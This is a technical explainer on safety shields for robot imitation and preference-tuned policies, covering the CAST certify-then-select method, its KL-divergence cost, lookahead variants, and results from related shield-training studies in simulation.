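A diffusion policy may be able to generate a path around the teapot even if the first chunk drawn from it would hit the teapot. CAST, the method in *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026), therefore draws several chunks, usually eight, from a frozen imitation policy at each decision and checks each one against the safety constraint. It executes the passing chunk that a group of five small networks rates most likely to complete the task. If none passes, it executes a corrected chunk or brakes.

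A chunk passes the check, and so counts as certified, if

$$\min_{j}\left[h(\hat{p}_j, \hat{\xi}_j) - m_j\right] \ge 0$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the gripper's predicted position at step $j$, $\hat{\xi}_j$ is the hazard's, and $h$ is the clearance between them beyond the required minimum. The margin $m_j$ allows for prediction errors and limits how quickly the arm may use up its clearance. In the full version, the steps also cover a braking manoeuvre after the chunk.

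Under the safety theorem, if the real errors stay within the margins, the constraint holds at every step of every certified chunk the robot executes. The proof does not depend on the ranking networks, so if they picked the worst certified chunk every time, the robot would do the task less well but the guarantee would still hold.

For a moving hazard, engineers can set the margins from recordings. Suppose they have 99 recorded episodes and accept a 5% failure rate. They find the largest forecast error in each episode and base the margin on the 95th smallest of these 99 errors. The chance of any violation in a new episode is then at most 5% plus the chance that the robot strays too far from its own predicted path.

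This second result assumes that new episodes resemble the recorded ones and that the hazard does not react to the robot, but a person who sees a hot cup coming usually does. Guaranteeing a low violation rate also takes a lot of data, and a limit of one in a million would require at least a million recorded episodes.

### The price of becoming safe

Moroncelli and Roveda also calculate how far CAST moves from the frozen policy. Let $s$ be the share of the frozen policy's chunks that pass the check. The closest policy in reverse KL that produces only certified chunks is the frozen policy with its uncertified chunks removed. Its distance from the original is $-\ln s$, the same formula as for removing a hazard from whole runs. If 20% of chunks pass, that distance is 1.61 nats.

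Choosing the best of $N$ chunks, instead of the first that passes, adds at most

$$\ln\frac{N s}{1-(1-s)^N}$$

which is 0.65 nats for eight chunks and $s = 0.2$. CAST then stays within 2.26 nats of the frozen policy whenever at least one of the eight passes, which happens 83% of the time.

The frozen policy has zero divergence from itself, although 80% of its chunks fail the check. If engineers tune that policy with a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, removing the uncertified chunks at this one decision incurs a penalty of 0.8 units of reward, while keeping them incurs none. If the preference reward doesn't account for the hazard, the penalty discourages the policy from becoming safe. Not every chunk that fails would cause harm, since the check includes safety margins, but the penalty would be the same if every one did.

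The theorem also implies that a shield that edits commands can make the reverse KL from the policy to its shielded version infinite, even if the shield only ever slows the arm by a millimetre per second. If a shield caps the gripper's approach at 0.4 metres per second, every faster command becomes exactly 0.4, but a policy that spreads its probability over a continuous range gives any exact speed a probability of zero.

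By the same argument, the divergence between PACS and the policy it protects is infinite, because PACS turns many different movements into a standstill. Yet PACS barely affected task success. How well the policy chooses its next action depends on whether the robot ends up in a familiar state, which a divergence between action distributions does not measure.

### When choosing beats correcting

In CAST's main test, a simulated arm had to move a can into a bin under constraints absent from its training. A run succeeded only if the arm completed the task without ever violating the constraint. The table compares CAST with a shield that corrects the policy's own chunk, and with a method that picks the highest-rated of the same eight chunks and then corrects it. Each figure comes from 200 runs.

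| Added constraint | Correct the policy's chunk | Choose, then correct | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 61% | 89% | 89% |
| Fast obstacle | 49% | 81% | 85% |
| Limit on effort | 37% | 46% | 70% |
| Ceiling and wall | 47% | 72% | 79% |
| Pillar | 53% | 86% | 86% |

The unshielded policy broke the constraint in up to 73.5% of runs, the correcting shield in at most 2.5%, and CAST in at most 0.5%.

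Most of CAST's lead over the correcting shield comes from ranking, since executing the first certified chunk without ranking did about as well as correcting. The policy was also weak. With no constraint, it completed 56% of runs, and picking the best of eight chunks raised that to 91%. On an easier lifting task, every certified method reached 94% to 97%, so ranking had little left to improve.

The order of the two steps matters when the correction is large. The effort limit, which caps the average squared size of the arm's commands, doesn't protect anyone directly, but it forces large corrections. At one tight setting, CAST succeeded in 53% of runs, while choosing a chunk first and then scaling it down succeeded in 16%. Scaling down the policy's own chunk without any ranking succeeded in 26%. When scaling comes last, the robot executes a movement that the networks never rated. On a second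 task, where the effort limits required smaller corrections, choosing first did slightly better than CAST.

### Safe now, stuck later

Suppose a hand is resting near the end of the cup arm's near route. The start of the route is clear, so a chunk that sets off along it passes the check. A few chunks later, the gripper is in front of the hand. No demonstrator turned back from there, so the only certified chunks left are ones that brake.

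Moroncelli and Roveda reproduced this with a simulated wheeled robot that had learned to pass an obstacle on either side. They then blocked one side with a forbidden zone. The robot never entered the zone, but with CAST it stalled before the goal in 15% of runs and succeeded in 81%.

Their remedy, CAST-V, looks further ahead. It simulates four continuations of each certified chunk, then picks the highest-rated chunk for which at least two continuations still have a certified chunk available at each of the next eight decisions. Success rose to 99%. Looking only four decisions ahead gave 80%, no better than CAST, because the lookahead has to cover the time the robot takes to commit to a side.

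CAST's success fell from 81% to 14% when it drew 1,024 chunks per decision instead of eight. The ranking networks had learned which chunks complete the task when there is no zone, and drawing more chunks gave them more chances to pick one they overrated.

The same thing could happen with a ranking learned from preferences. Suppose the cup arm's policy takes each route half the time, and people prefer the near route because it is faster. If a hand blocks the far end of the near route, an arm that draws one chunk still takes the free route half the time. An arm that draws eight chunks and picks the one ranked highest takes the free route only if all eight chunks take it, which happens 0.4% of the time.

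A correction that enforces one constraint can cause a different accident. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the correcting shield always kept the aircraft out of a no-fly zone, but its changes to the thrust made the aircraft crash in 56% of flights. The success rate was 44% with that shield and 93% with CAST-V.

CAST-V needs a model to simulate the continuations. For the arm tasks, this model was a copy of the simulator, which a real robot would not have, and even then CAST-V did no better than CAST. A version that learns from logs of earlier runs avoids the simulation. It reached 95% with the wheeled robot and 98% with the quadrotor.

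CAST's violations came from its fallback. In one set of arm tests, the 554 runs in which every chunk passed the check had no violations, and in every run with a violation the robot had executed at least one chunk that failed. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, replacing uncertified corrections with the braking manoeuvre stored from the last certified chunk raised CAST's success rate from 60% to 81%. The remaining contacts all happened when the pedestrian reached the robot after it had stopped. All of CAST's tests were in simulation.

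### When none of the policy's movements is safe

Choosing among a policy's chunks works only if some of them are safe. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested this with the best possible predictor, an exact copy of the simulator. The policy was π0.5, and most of the safety rules came from *SafeVLA-Bench*. On one group of tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

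However, at more than 40% of the decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 sampled chunks was safe. If 5% of the policy's chunks had been safe at such a decision, all 64 would be unsafe only about 4% of the time. The closest safe policy at these decisions is therefore probably at least 3 nats away, and may not exist.

In those cases Bolla's filter could lift the arm, either straight up or away from the nearest object. Trying only these two movements whenever the first chunk was unsafe, without ranking other chunks, made nearly as many runs safe as the full filter did.

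Learned predictors did not replace the simulator. Bolla trained networks that recognised dangerous situations well, but within a given situation they rated a safe chunk above an unsafe one only about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The full filter was also too slow for a real robot, needing 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first chunk was unsafe.

More varied demonstrations give a policy more behaviours to choose from and prepare it for the places a shield sends it. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, each policy learned a task from 200 demonstrations. Success rates with the shield rose from 5–40% to 65–75% when 150 of the demonstrations took deliberately varied routes with no obstacle in the way, and to 75–90% when the 150 instead showed different ways around an obstacle.

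Policies trained on varied routes still needed the shield. Without it, they avoided a familiar obstacle in 80% of runs and an unfamiliar one in 50%. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so differences of 10 or 15 percentage points could be due to chance.

### Training with the shield active

Engineers can also train the policy with the shield correcting its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this loses no long-run performance compared with optimising directly under hard safety constraints, provided the shield is ideal, meaning that it stops every unsafe action and interferes as little as possible. Real shields, however, block some safe actions and miss some unsafe ones.

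In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. With a learned shield active during training and play, their robots won 76.5% of simulated games and avoided violations in 90%.

The researchers then added the same shield to four kinds of policy trained without it. The share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7 points and stayed far below 76.5%. These policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the shield kept interrupting them. In a version of the game with fixed attacking and defending roles, the strongest of the four won 68% of its games without the shield and 46% with it.

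Training behind a shield can also make a policy depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compared several versions of a simple simulated navigation task, each in 1,000 test environments:

| Training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
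| Shield and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the shield performed worse once the shield was removed than a policy trained without one. Nothing in its training discouraged unsafe commands, because the shield always corrected them. The safety reward penalises the policy whenever the shield intervenes, so the policy learns to propose safe commands itself. That reward produced nearly all of the improvement in performance without the shield, while the shield prevented collisions during training.

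Yang and colleagues use the combination so that they can remove the shield after training, and a real humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. For the cup arm, however, removing the shield raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which favours keeping it.

### Shielding a preference-tuned policy

PACS and CAST both protected imitation policies. The policies trained with an active shield learned from rewards for winning or reaching a goal, not from human preferences. No one appears to have directly tested a shield on a preference-tuned robot policy. The shield's guarantee would still hold, but it is less clear whether the tuned policy would still finish its tasks.

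Tuning could make that harder by removing alternatives. Suppose the reference policy takes the far route 90% of the time and the near route 10%, and the near route earns one more unit of reward because people prefer speed. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best tuned policy takes the near route 45% of the time. If a hand then blocks that route, a set of eight chunks almost always includes one that takes the far route. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy takes the near route 99.96% of the time, and only about one set in 300 includes the alternative. The shield protects the hand in both cases, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the arm will usually stop and wait. A divergence penalty helps by preserving the variety that a method like CAST needs.

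If people compare runs recorded with the shield active, engineers also have to decide whether the preference label applies to the policy's command or to the shield's corrected one. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards a hand, the shield cuts this to 0.4, and the person likes the run. Training on the policy's own command makes 0.8 more likely. This is harmless while the shield corrects the speed, but if the sensors miss a hand, the robot could approach it at 0.8. Training on the corrected command avoids this problem, as would a penalty for each intervention like the one in *CBF-RL*.

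The penalty can also cause trouble where the shield sends the arm, because a reference trained on ordinary demonstrations may behave erratically there. Engineers could add varied demonstrations before they freeze the reference, so it learns how to continue from those positions.
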